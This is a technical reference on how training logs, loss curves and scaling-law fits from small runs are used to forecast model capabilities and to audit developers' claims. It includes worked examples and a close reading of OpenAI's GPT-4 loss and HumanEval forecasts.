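# Loss curves and training logs as evidence for predicting and confirming AI model capabilities

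## What a training run records and what an auditor could use it for

A training log is the time-stamped record that software keeps while a developer trains an AI model. For a large language model, the log holds up to millions of readings of the model's prediction error, known as the loss, along with the settings of the run, the state of the hardware and often some test scores. A loss curve plots the loss against training time. Engineers use these records to adjust a run and to repair it when it breaks. Auditors and regulators could use them to check a developer's claims, such as that its next model will reach a certain level of capability or that a finished model falls short of a dangerous one. By the time a developer makes such a claim, it usually has many records that might confirm or undermine it.

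### Loss, perplexity and held-out text

Training software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to slightly raise the probability of the token that did come next. Each adjustment is called a step and uses a large batch of text.

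If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. That is zero when the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The average over a text of *T* tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position *t*, and loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in that vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.8 nats per token. OPEN-1B finished training with a loss of 2.58.

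Some developers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. It expresses the model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely options. A loss of 0.70 nats per token, or about 1.0 bit, is a perplexity of about 2.0, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity contains the same information as the loss and has the same main weakness. Both are measured per token, and developers split text into tokens differently, so their figures may not be directly comparable.

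The meaning of a loss value depends on which text it was measured on. Training loss is measured on the batch the model is learning from at that step. Held-out loss is measured on a fixed set of text that the developer keeps out of training and uses only for measurement. In the OPEN-1B run, held-out loss fell at every milestone, from 2.65 after 150 billion tokens to 2.61 after 250 billion and 2.58 at the end, after 400 billion. The average training loss at the same points was 2.56, 2.66 and 2.60, which could be misread as a sign that the model stopped improving early. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the pattern in training loss to the changing mix of web pages, code and mathematics in the batches, and they treat the training curve as "a stability diagnostic only".

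A deliberate change of data can move the loss much further. The K2 Team, a group at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, published the full training logs of six models with *K2-Horizon* (2026). Partway through training the largest model, the team switched to a new mix of text and restarted the optimizer, the part of the software that computes the adjustments. The loss averaged 0.88 just before the switch and 1.10 just after it. Eight trillion tokens later, it had fallen only to 0.98. An outsider who saw only the loss curve might conclude that the second half of the run had made the model worse.

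### Checkpoints, compute and the stages of training

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. Developers normally save checkpoints so that a run that crashes can resume from the last one. *FALC* (2026), a framework for forensic work on AI systems, counts checkpoints among the artifacts that investigators can use to see how a model changed during training. An auditor can also run a new test on an old checkpoint, whereas a log contains only the measurements taken at the time. But checkpoints are large, and developers delete most of them. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps and usually kept one every 5,000 for evaluation, or roughly one in twenty.

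Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. It grows with the size of the model and the amount of text, and there is more than one way to count it. Chip-hours are a poor substitute, because two developers could report the same chip-hours when one had done about five times as much training computation. OPEN-1B was trained on 48 Nvidia H100 chips for 27.8 days, but its unusual arithmetic, designed for exact replay, used only about 5% of the chips' peak speed. Ordinary software on the same machines reached about 27%.

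Most large models go through several stages, and the log means something different in each. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest, is next-token prediction on a very large body of text, which for the K2-Horizon flagship was 15.1 trillion tokens. The K2 Team followed it with "mid-training", which continued next-token prediction on another 1.9 trillion tokens of longer and more carefully chosen documents. Then came reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a checking program scores the outcome, and the software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The team ran RL separately for five domains, merged the results into one model, then fine-tuned it on worked demonstrations. In deployment, the model answers users, and its operator pays for inference compute, the computation used for each answer.

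The familiar loss curve comes from pretraining. In RL, the quantity to watch is the score on tasks, and a model can get much better at tasks without getting any better at predicting web pages. This difference is likely to matter more over time because, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the international expert report of that name, improvements in capability increasingly come from the stages after pretraining.

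### What the log holds and who sees it

Logs differ between developers, but a pretraining log usually has most of the following.

| Entry | Example | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Step number and tokens seen | 450,000 steps of 33.6 million tokens each for the K2-Horizon flagship | Fixes the size of the run, and with it much of the compute claim |
| Training loss at every step | About 0.88 late in the flagship's first phase | Shows whether the run went smoothly |
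| Held-out loss at intervals | 2.58 at the end of OPEN-1B | The natural figure to hold against a loss forecast |
| Learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and batch size | A doubled batch for the last tenth of OPEN-1B | Accounts for bends in the curve that come from the settings |
| Gradient norm (how strong a correction the batch calls for) | A median of 0.13 and a peak of 7.06 in OPEN-1B | Marks moments of instability |
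| Hardware use and interruptions | Seven segments over 29.5 days for OPEN-1B | Exposes gaps and unexplained hours |
| Test scores on checkpoints | Tests after each mid-training stage of K2-Horizon | Dates the point at which the model reached a level |

Some of the most useful entries are notes written by people. Without them, an auditor would have no explanation for a sudden change of slope in the loss curve. When Meta trained a 175-billion-parameter model for *OPT* (2022), hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and when the loss diverged, the engineers lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint. Meta released the logbook.

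Restarts also split a run into branches. After a bad stretch, engineers rewind to a checkpoint and try again, and the abandoned stretch never enters the final model. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report on an earlier model, describes how the team rebuilt a "clean" run by stitching together the chain of checkpoints that led to the finished model. This is a reasonable curve to plot, but it omits the abandoned branches. For the K2-Horizon flagship, the team counted 40 rewinds that went further back than the latest checkpoint, and 69% of the sudden jumps in loss in the first phase occurred on branches it later discarded. An auditor who receives only the clean curve therefore sees a much more stable run than the actual one.

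The usual readers of a training log are the developer's own engineers. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that the usual tracking tools record settings, datasets, code versions and scores in fine detail, but serve developers and tend to leave out who approved what, and why. Outsiders get far less information. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements for disclosure about pretraining. Only two releases met the requirement for final training compute, though some of the others gave chip-hours or a budget without enough detail to qualify. None met the requirement on overlap between training text and test questions. Later releases in the same family disclosed less in 11 of 24 comparisons and more in six. All 41 were models whose weights anyone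 can download, so the sample did not include the closed models of the leading companies.

Auditors inside a company could see more than outside auditors. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) include logs, codebases and evaluations among the information internal auditors might need. They note that technical access improves assurance but also creates more ways for secrets to leak.

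### Three claims that a record might support

People who appeal to training records tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim an auditor could check is that the developer made a forecast before it knew the result. The log of the finished run cannot establish this alone, because it doesn't record what anyone expected. The auditor also needs a dated forecast, precise enough to be proved wrong, and a record of how far the run had progressed on that date. The date matters because the loss may already have been close to its final value. OPEN-1B's held-out loss was 2.61 after 250 billion tokens and 2.58 at the end, so anyone who gave the current value as a forecast at 250 billion tokens would have been within 0.03 of the final loss.

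A developer may also claim that its finished model reached a certain score on a test, or that it can or cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The best way to check such a claim is to test the model itself. Scores in the log also help if they belong to the version the developer released. The scores and the released model can come from different versions for innocent reasons. The K2 Team notes, for example, that two of the benchmark scores for its 3.7-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models come from later checkpoints, which it had trained further to stop the models from repeating themselves.

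The remaining claim is that the developer trained the model on the declared data with the declared recipe. *SciCheck* (2026) summarises proof-of-learning, in which the trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier re-runs part of the logged training. Later researchers found ways to forge a passing log with less work than honest training takes. OPEN-1B goes further by letting anyone replay any single step and compare the result bit for bit, but this made training about five times slower.

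This reference covers forecasts of a model's capabilities and the levels those capabilities reach. It discusses the model's origin only where the forecasts or levels depend on it, because a forecast that matches an invented log is useless.

### What makes evidence strong in an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, which then gives assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. It distinguishes verification, which confirms a specific claim such as a training compute figure, from evaluation, which measures a system's properties. Checking a forecast counts as verification, and running a new test on the model counts as evaluation. The paper also grades audits into four levels of assurance.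 An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and still relies heavily on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors will have to take claims about compute on trust at the lower levels.

An auditor first needs a claim that evidence could settle. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets out conditions that carry over well to training. The claim should specify its scope, the records that would decide it and who writes those records. If required evidence is missing, the auditor should judge the claim undecidable, not false.

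Financial auditors have worked on the quality of evidence for much longer. In the US, *AS 1105*, a standard from the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies (the PCAOB), requires evidence to be both relevant and reliable. For training records, four qualities matter most.

Training logs are recorded during the run, because software writes a row at every step. It is harder to verify when a forecast was made, because a developer can first publish it after the run has ended, leaving readers with only the developer's word for the date.

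**The log is hard to alter.** Ojewale and colleagues want entries that nobody can change later without leaving a trace. The PCAOB standard treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company. It also requires an auditor who uses the company's own data to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them. Completeness is harder to test, because a developer can protect a log from later changes and still leave out the failed runs, or the small runs that would have undermined the forecast.

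Evidence that auditors can reproduce themselves is better than evidence they receive second-hand. They can refit a forecast from the logged numbers on a laptop. To repeat a test on a saved checkpoint, they need some computing time and access to the weights, which requires more cooperation from the developer. Repeating the whole training run is not feasible for a frontier model.

An auditor needs evidence that bears on the claim being checked. A million rows of logged loss are strong evidence about loss, but not necessarily about capabilities, and under the PCAOB standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Loss is comparatively easy to predict, as OpenAI showed when it forecast GPT-4's loss from far smaller runs, but capabilities are often harder to predict. OPEN-1B's held-out loss fell at every milestone, yet the finished model scored 48.6% on HellaSwag, which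 tests everyday sentence completion, and 25.9% on MMLU, which uses exam questions. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test.

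## How the final loss is forecast from smaller training runs

Developers forecast the loss of a large training run by training much smaller models and extending the trend in their losses. A formula that describes such a trend is called a scaling law, and OpenAI used one to forecast GPT-4's loss. Anyone who has the losses of the small runs can repeat the calculation, but judging whether those runs were a sound basis for it is harder. Two well-known studies used much the same method and reached conflicting answers.

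### From small runs to a forecast

The developer first settles on a recipe: the model's design, the mix of training text, and rules for setting the learning rate and batch size at each model size. It trains a ladder of small models with that recipe and records each one's final loss on the same held-out text. It then looks for the three constants that bring this formula closest to the recorded losses:

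$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here *C* is training compute and *b* is negative, so the loss falls as compute rises. The developer forecasts the final loss by putting the planned run's compute into the formula.

The constant *c* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute. It is above zero because many sentences could sensibly continue in several ways. The rest of the loss, $aC^b$, is reducible, and *b* sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. With *b* = −0.1, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by about 0.79. The constant *a* is the reducible loss of a run with *C* = 1, so its value depends on the unit used for compute.

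*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the usual way of finding the constants. Software searches for the values that minimize the total penalty for gaps between the logarithms of the predicted and recorded losses, giving outliers less weight. The search can get stuck on a mediocre answer, so the software runs it from a grid of starting guesses and keeps the best result.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) published every step of such a forecast in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. They trained 435 models of 10 million to 500 million parameters to find good settings and kept those with the lowest loss for their compute. One group of models did better than the trend, probably because their batch sizes gave them more training steps, and the researchers dropped that group. The final fit used five runs, the largest with 411 million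 parameters. It accurately predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute as the five runs together. That ratio excludes the 435-model search, which was needed to choose the five runs.

Marin Community claims to extrapolate similarly far. Its model card for the Delphi family of language models, *About Delphi* (2026), cites the group's own report, *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*.

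### A worked example

Suppose compute is measured so that the large run equals 1, and the true curve is

$$L = 0.6 + 0.3\,C^{-0.1}$$

A run with one millionth of the target compute has a reducible loss of 0.3 × 10^0.6, or 1.19. Adding the irreducible loss of 0.6 gives a total of 1.79. At one ten-thousandth of the target compute, the total is 1.35, and at the target it is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.90. The developer can measure the first two losses with relatively little compute and has to infer the third.

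The irreducible loss, *c*, is hard to estimate because the small runs all have losses far above 0.6, so they provide little information about where the curve will level off. The table shows the effect of assuming different values for *c*, then choosing *a* and *b* so that the curve still passes exactly through the runs at one millionth and one ten-thousandth of the compute. A third run, at one hundred-thousandth of the compute, has a true loss of 1.549 and serves as a check.

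| Assumed *c* | Fitted *b* | Fitted *a* | Predicted loss of the check run | Forecast for the large run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.061 | 0.770 | 1.558 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | −0.090 | 0.371 | 1.551 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 (true) | −0.100 | 0.300 | 1.549 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | −0.112 | 0.233 | 1.546 | 0.93 |

With *c* at 0.5, the curve's prediction for the check run is off by only 0.002, which a forecaster could easily attribute to chance variation between runs. The forecast for the large run is off by 0.03, about twelve times as much. On this curve, a developer would need roughly 2.7 times the compute to lower the loss by 0.03.

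Leaving out the constant, which represents irreducible loss, causes the largest forecast errors, and people do make this mistake with real models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to small models and extrapolated to models of up to 12 billion parameters. Without the constant, the curve predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the largest model. Adding the constant cut the average error from about 22% to 6% on one set of models and to 10% on another, which is still large for a loss forecast.

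### Splitting compute between parameters and data

A developer can spend the same compute on a large model that reads little text or a small one that reads a lot. The most widely used formula for this choice comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is again the irreducible loss. The *N* term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the *D* term is the extra loss from limited data.

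Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND*. With *C* fixed, a larger *N* means a smaller *D*. Putting *D* = *C*/6*N* into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives the best split:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Combining this condition with *C* = 6*ND* makes all three quantities power laws in compute:

$$N \propto C^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D \propto C^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad L - E \propto C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

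This is the one-variable formula again, with *c* = *E* and *b* = −αβ/(α+β). If α and β are both 0.2, *b* is −0.1, as in the worked example. The best model size and the best amount of text then both grow with the square root of compute.

The one-variable formula therefore holds only if every run in the ladder splits its compute by the same rule. Many developers deliberately train a smaller model on more text than the best split would give it, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Gadre and colleagues found that this leaves *b* about the same but changes *a*. A ladder trained at 20 tokens per parameter would forecast too low a loss for a model trained at 600, unless the fit accounted for the ratio.

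### Why equally good fits can disagree

In the worked example, the forecaster picked a wrong value for *c*. Fitting software in effect does the same when several sets of constants match the data almost equally well. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that an uncertain exponent widens a forecast's error in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the small runs, and that uncertainty about the irreducible loss widens it further because the estimates of all three constants depend on one another.

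Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much such fits can differ. On synthetic data, they found two curves whose fitting error was within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the compute of the largest small run, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. They then ran the usual fitting procedure on four real ladders of training runs, including Meta's for Llama 3, and searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. These alternatives differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread came from poor optimization, since the usual procedure had missed the best achievable fit by 2% to 180%.

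The uncertainty looks worse as a factor of compute than as a difference in loss, because the curves are nearly flat at that scale. In the worked example, 14 times the compute would lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.83, which is still far too wide a range for a forecast given to two decimal places. One of the four ladders was Delphi, whose builders report extrapolating 300 times past the fit. Even a ladder with that result can be compatible with quite different forecasts, so one success is weaker evidence for the method than it looks.

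The choice of formula adds a further error that better fitting cannot remove. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula adds the model-size and data terms, while *Skaling* (2026) tested a variant in which they interact. When fitted on low-compute runs and tested on 112 high-compute ones, the variant had an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the additive formula's error.

### The dispute between Kaplan and Hoffmann

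In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the study that popularized scaling laws, concluding that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is training compute. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues got $C^{0.50}$. For a hundredfold increase in compute, Kaplan's result implies a model 29 times larger trained on 3.5 times as much text, while Hoffmann's implies a model ten times larger trained on ten times as much text. OpenAI had relied on the 2020 result to choose GPT-3's size. Hoffmann and colleagues used theirs to train Chinchilla, a model of about 70 billion parameters that outperformed larger models with similar compute budgets.

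The two teams disagreed about how best to split compute. This is a different question from what the final loss will be, but both teams answered it with ladders of small runs, and the reasons for their disagreement apply to loss forecasts as well. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, since Kaplan's team had not matched the gradual lowering of the learning rate to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's setup and its unadjusted exponent of nearly 0.88, then changed one feature at a time. The exponents below come from one of their two datasets, and the other gave similar values.

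| Change to the setup | Exponent for the best model size | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (Kaplan's setup) | 0.84 | |
| Count the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 | Leaving it out understated compute by about 10% in larger models and 90% in the smallest |
| Scale the warmup, when the learning rate rises from zero, to model size | 0.60 | Small models reached their best amount of text before the warmup had ended |
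| Match the lowering of the learning rate to each run | 0.57 | The cause that Hoffmann and colleagues suspected |
| Tune batch size and optimizer settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | Small models took only a few hundred training steps |

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan's team counted parameters, and little of it to the suspected cause. The team left the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, out of the model size. This mattered because they used small models, where those parameters make up a large share of the total. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study under the same conditions, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

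The explanations differ in emphasis, but both involve errors that were large in the smallest models and shrank as the models grew. Such errors are especially damaging to a forecast because they change the slope of the curve, which matters more the further the curve is extrapolated. An error that was the same in every run would only shift the curve up or down.

Hoffmann's paper used three methods to find the best split between model size and training text, and one disagreed with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that Besiroglu and colleagues showed in 2024 that the disagreement came from faults in the optimizer and from rounding the published constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei add that the same group found the paper's confidence intervals implausibly narrow because the fitting software had stopped too early. Besiroglu's group didn't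 have the original losses, so it recovered 245 data points from a chart in the PDF. Despite these problems, the paper's main recommendation, to scale model size and training text equally, has held up.

### How much tuning the small runs need

Porian's results suggest that badly chosen hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size) harm small models most. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined how much searching it takes to avoid bad choices. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 million and 134 million to make decisions about the method, and kept a 268-million-parameter model for the final test. They drew hyperparameters at random from wide ranges, trying more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest.

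They then tested what a less thorough team would have found. With 4 configurations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the losses were still too noisy to fit one reliably. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. So many configurations were needed because good settings are rare in small models. Among the 4-million-parameter models, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters.

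Poor tuning also makes the forecast for the large run too low if the smallest models are the worst tuned, because their losses are too high and the fitted curve is then too steep. In the worked example, if bad settings had raised the loss at one millionth of the compute by 0.05, the forecast would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.88, even with *c* correctly held at 0.6.

In this study, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut the squared error on the test model by 98%. This is compatible with Porian's finding that the schedule hardly matters for the best split, because a change can lower the loss a lot while barely changing the best model size. The method of counting parameters mattered little here, although Pearce and Song had named it as the main cause of the older dispute.

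Even thorough tuning did not make distant forecasts reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each time to a separate sample of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The curves agreed near the data but separated further out, because the samples gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss. The same problem arose when they compared two model designs. The trailing design eventually overtook the other if each had its own irreducible loss, but not if they shared a single value. Their successful test also covered only an eightfold increase in model size, from 34 million to 268 million parameters. A developer's ladder usually includes much larger models, which are easier to tune, so not every developer needs to try 256 configurations per size.

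### What published scaling laws leave out

Readers of a published scaling law often can't tell how much tuning went into it. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a power law. Only 28 described how they had fitted the curve, 19 shared analysis code and 17 provided scores or checkpoints. Most did not report any meaningful check of the law they had fitted. The survey found that most of the papers did not provide enough for outsiders to attempt a replication. It did not rerun all these studies, so it does not show that scaling laws fail to replicate, though it is sometimes cited as showing this.

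Li and colleagues refitted three datasets themselves, varying one decision at a time, and every decision they examined affected the result. The most worrying case for an auditor is their refit of the 245 recovered Chinchilla points. When they started the search from the constants that Hoffmann's team had published, the software returned almost the same constants. Starting from the full grid of 4,500 guesses led to a different law that fitted the data better. An auditor who starts from the developer's published constants may therefore confirm them even if another law fits the data better.

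The range of runs also affected the estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters. Using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a best ratio below 18 for large budgets, while using only runs with at least 22 gave one above 22.

### What an auditor needs before a fit counts as evidence

An auditor should ask for every small run, including those the developer left out of the fit, and the reason for each omission. A developer can have good reasons to omit runs. For example, Lourie and colleagues discarded the two shortest training lengths because the formula fit them badly, and Gadre and colleagues removed models that had performed suspiciously well. But when a fit uses only a handful of runs, a developer could change the forecast substantially by dropping one. The auditor can add the omitted runs back, refit the curve and see how much the forecast changes.

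The record should also include how many configurations the developer tried at each model size, the ranges searched, and how far the best result was from the rest. If the best result at some size is at the edge of the range searched, better settings probably lie outside it. Developers have little excuse for neglecting extra tuning at the smallest sizes, because it takes little compute. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run of a billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters.

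Before the large run, the developer needs to fix the formula, the held-out text, the method of counting compute and the rule for leaving out runs. Otherwise it could try several formulas after seeing the final loss and present the one that matched. The developer can legitimately update the forecast using the large run's early losses, but the result is a new forecast with a later date. An auditor can test the formula without waiting for the large run by setting aside the biggest of the small runs and predicting its loss from the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this kind of test and advises checking the remaining errors for a pattern. If the curve is too high at the smallest and largest scales fitted and too low in between, the formula is probably wrong, even if the errors are small.

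A forecast needs an error interval that covers both random variation between runs and the forecasts of all curves that fit about equally well. For the three-constant formula, Mlodozeniec and Frei's software can calculate each end of that range of forecasts in under a minute, but the five-constant version required too much computation at the precision they wanted. A wide interval reflects the uncertainty accurately but makes the forecast a weak test. If the developer in the worked example had forecast a loss between 0.87 and 0.93, a run with anything from about a third to 2.7 times the declared compute would have passed.

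## The GPT-4 forecast and what outsiders could check

The best-known forecast from small runs is OpenAI's for GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. OpenAI predicted the model's final loss and how often it would solve certain programming problems. It reported both predictions as successes in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and they may well have been, but OpenAI kept private almost everything an auditor would need to confirm them.

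OpenAI had a practical reason to forecast GPT-4's performance, because the training run was too large to tune by trial and error. The company needed methods that behaved the same way at small and large scale. On its launch page, OpenAI described GPT-4 as its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict.

### The loss forecast

OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methodology as GPT-4 and measured their final loss on an internal codebase that it had kept out of the training data. It then fitted the three-constant formula from the previous section and extended the curve to GPT-4. The smaller models used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, so this extrapolation was far longer than the 300-fold ones in that section. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started and, by its own account, used no partial results.

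The published chart shows GPT-4 on the fitted curve, at about 1.2 bits per word. OpenAI said the prediction was highly accurate but did not publish figures for the predicted loss, the actual loss or the gap between them. The chart's vertical axis runs from 1 to 6 bits per word, so a miss of 0.04 bits (about 0.03 nats) would take up less than 1% of its height, and few readers would notice it. In the earlier worked example, a difference of that size in loss corresponded to 2.7 times the compute.

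The choice of text had a similar drawback. A private codebase makes good held-out data because it is unlikely to have leaked into a training set collected from the web, but because it is private, nobody outside OpenAI can measure a model's loss on it.

### The programming forecast

The other prediction used HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each ask for a short Python function, which a program then tests. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law:

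$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over a set of problems *P*, and α and *k* are positive constants. The left side is zero if every attempt passes, and it grows as pass rates fall. OpenAI did not publish the constants, so this example uses invented values. If *k* is 0.2 and the left side is 4 for a model trained with 1/1,000 of the target compute, the left side falls to about 1 at the target compute, because $1{,}000^{0.2}$ is about 4. With natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the pass rates then rises from about 2% to 37%.

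The logarithm of a pass rate is undefined when the rate is zero, and a model that solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of failing all of its first 1,000. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute.

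This exclusion is statistically reasonable, but it limits what a safety auditor can learn from the forecast, because auditors mostly want to know about abilities that small models lack and the large one might have. OpenAI hypothesized that the power law holds for every problem in HumanEval, but this hypothesis matters most, and is hardest to test, on the 15 problems OpenAI left out.

OpenAI plotted only the third-easiest bucket, which contained 23 problems, or 14% of the full set. It described the prediction for that bucket as very accurate and those for the other buckets as almost as good. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted, but OpenAI did not say by how much or why. The formula may be partly responsible, because it has no constant term like the irreducible loss and so implies that failures disappear with enough compute. If a few easy problems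 had ambiguous instructions or faulty tests, some failures would remain at any scale.

The forecast also did not cover the score most readers would look up, GPT-4's reported 67.0% on HumanEval. That score is an ordinary average over all the problems, and an average of logarithms can't be converted into it without the pass rates on individual problems. For example, pass rates of 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%.

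### A trend that reversed

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of a task called Hindsight Neglect. In this task, the model has to judge from the odds whether someone was right to take a bet, and ignore the outcome, since a good bet sometimes loses and a bad one sometimes wins. Hindsight Neglect was one of the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse.

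Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have forecast a poor score, and OpenAI did not claim to have predicted the reversal. This comparison is looser than the other two because its five models came from different generations and were not a series of sizes trained with one recipe. Still, the earlier trend was smooth, and a forecaster could not have predicted the reversal from those scores alone.

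### Which statements anyone could confirm

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason. Both charts set GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can see how far OpenAI extrapolated but not how much compute any of the models used. The report also lacks the fitted constants, an error interval and a dated public copy of either prediction. OpenAI had spent six months aligning the model before launch, so it published the forecasts long after it could have known the final loss.

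The table shows who could check OpenAI's main statements. It assumes that the company kept the relevant records.

| OpenAI's statement | An outsider | An auditor with full access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's final loss matched the forecast | No, because the test text is private | Yes, by measuring the final checkpoint on the same code |
| The curve follows from the smaller runs | Partly, by reading points off the chart | Yes, by refitting the logged losses |
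| The smaller runs used at most 1/10,000 of the compute, or 1/1,000 for HumanEval | No | Yes, from the training logs |
| OpenAI made the loss forecast shortly after the run began | No | Yes, from a dated copy |
| The forecasts used nothing learned from the run | No | Only in part |
| GPT-4 solved the 23 plotted problems about as often as predicted | No, because OpenAI did not list them | Yes, by testing the same checkpoint |
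| The power law holds for the hardest problems too | No | Not with a practical number of attempts |

An outsider could read the points off the chart and refit the curve, as Besiroglu's group did with the Chinchilla paper. This would show whether the line follows from the plotted points, but not whether OpenAI plotted every run.

Outsiders could also run all of HumanEval on the GPT-4 that OpenAI released, but OpenAI had trained that version further on human feedback. OpenAI reported that this training left average multiple-choice exam scores about the same but made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right. The training had therefore changed the probabilities the model gave to different answers. Pass rates over many attempts depend on those probabilities, so a mismatch between an outsider's results and the forecast would be weak evidence against the forecast.

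Nobody can fully confirm that the forecasters ignored the run in progress. An auditor could show that the prediction matches what the smaller runs imply, but early losses from the large run could still have influenced which formula and which small runs the forecasters used. A copy of the forecast dated before the first training step would have ruled this out. Even more of the run could have influenced the HumanEval predictions, since OpenAI registered them "before training completed", which could mean any time up to the last day. The company added, however, that it had used only information available before training.

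The number of forecasts matters as well. OpenAI wrote that it had predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance. If it had also forecast results on a dozen other tests and been wrong about most of them, the two published successes would be much less impressive. There is no evidence that this happened, but only someone with access to the company's records could rule it out.

In 2022, OpenAI could have published predicted pass rates on a list of named problems without revealing GPT-4's size or compute. The main drawback would have been telling competitors how good the model was likely to be.

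### An outside forecast of the same model

McAleese's *GPT-4 Predictions* appeared in February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release. McAleese had no access to OpenAI's records and worked from published scaling laws and the results of earlier models. He guessed that GPT-4's training compute was 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP and estimated its loss from that. He then converted the loss into a score on MMLU, a test of exam questions, using a straight line fitted to the losses and scores of earlier models.

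McAleese predicted 79.4%, and OpenAI reported 86.4%. His forecast was closer than a guess that GPT-4 would match the previous record of 75.2%. He expected the model to get 20.6% of the questions wrong and it got 13.6% wrong, so he predicted about one and a half times as many errors as it made. Comparing errors is a better way to judge the miss than taking it as a share of the score, which gives about 8%, because a score near 100% has little room left to rise.

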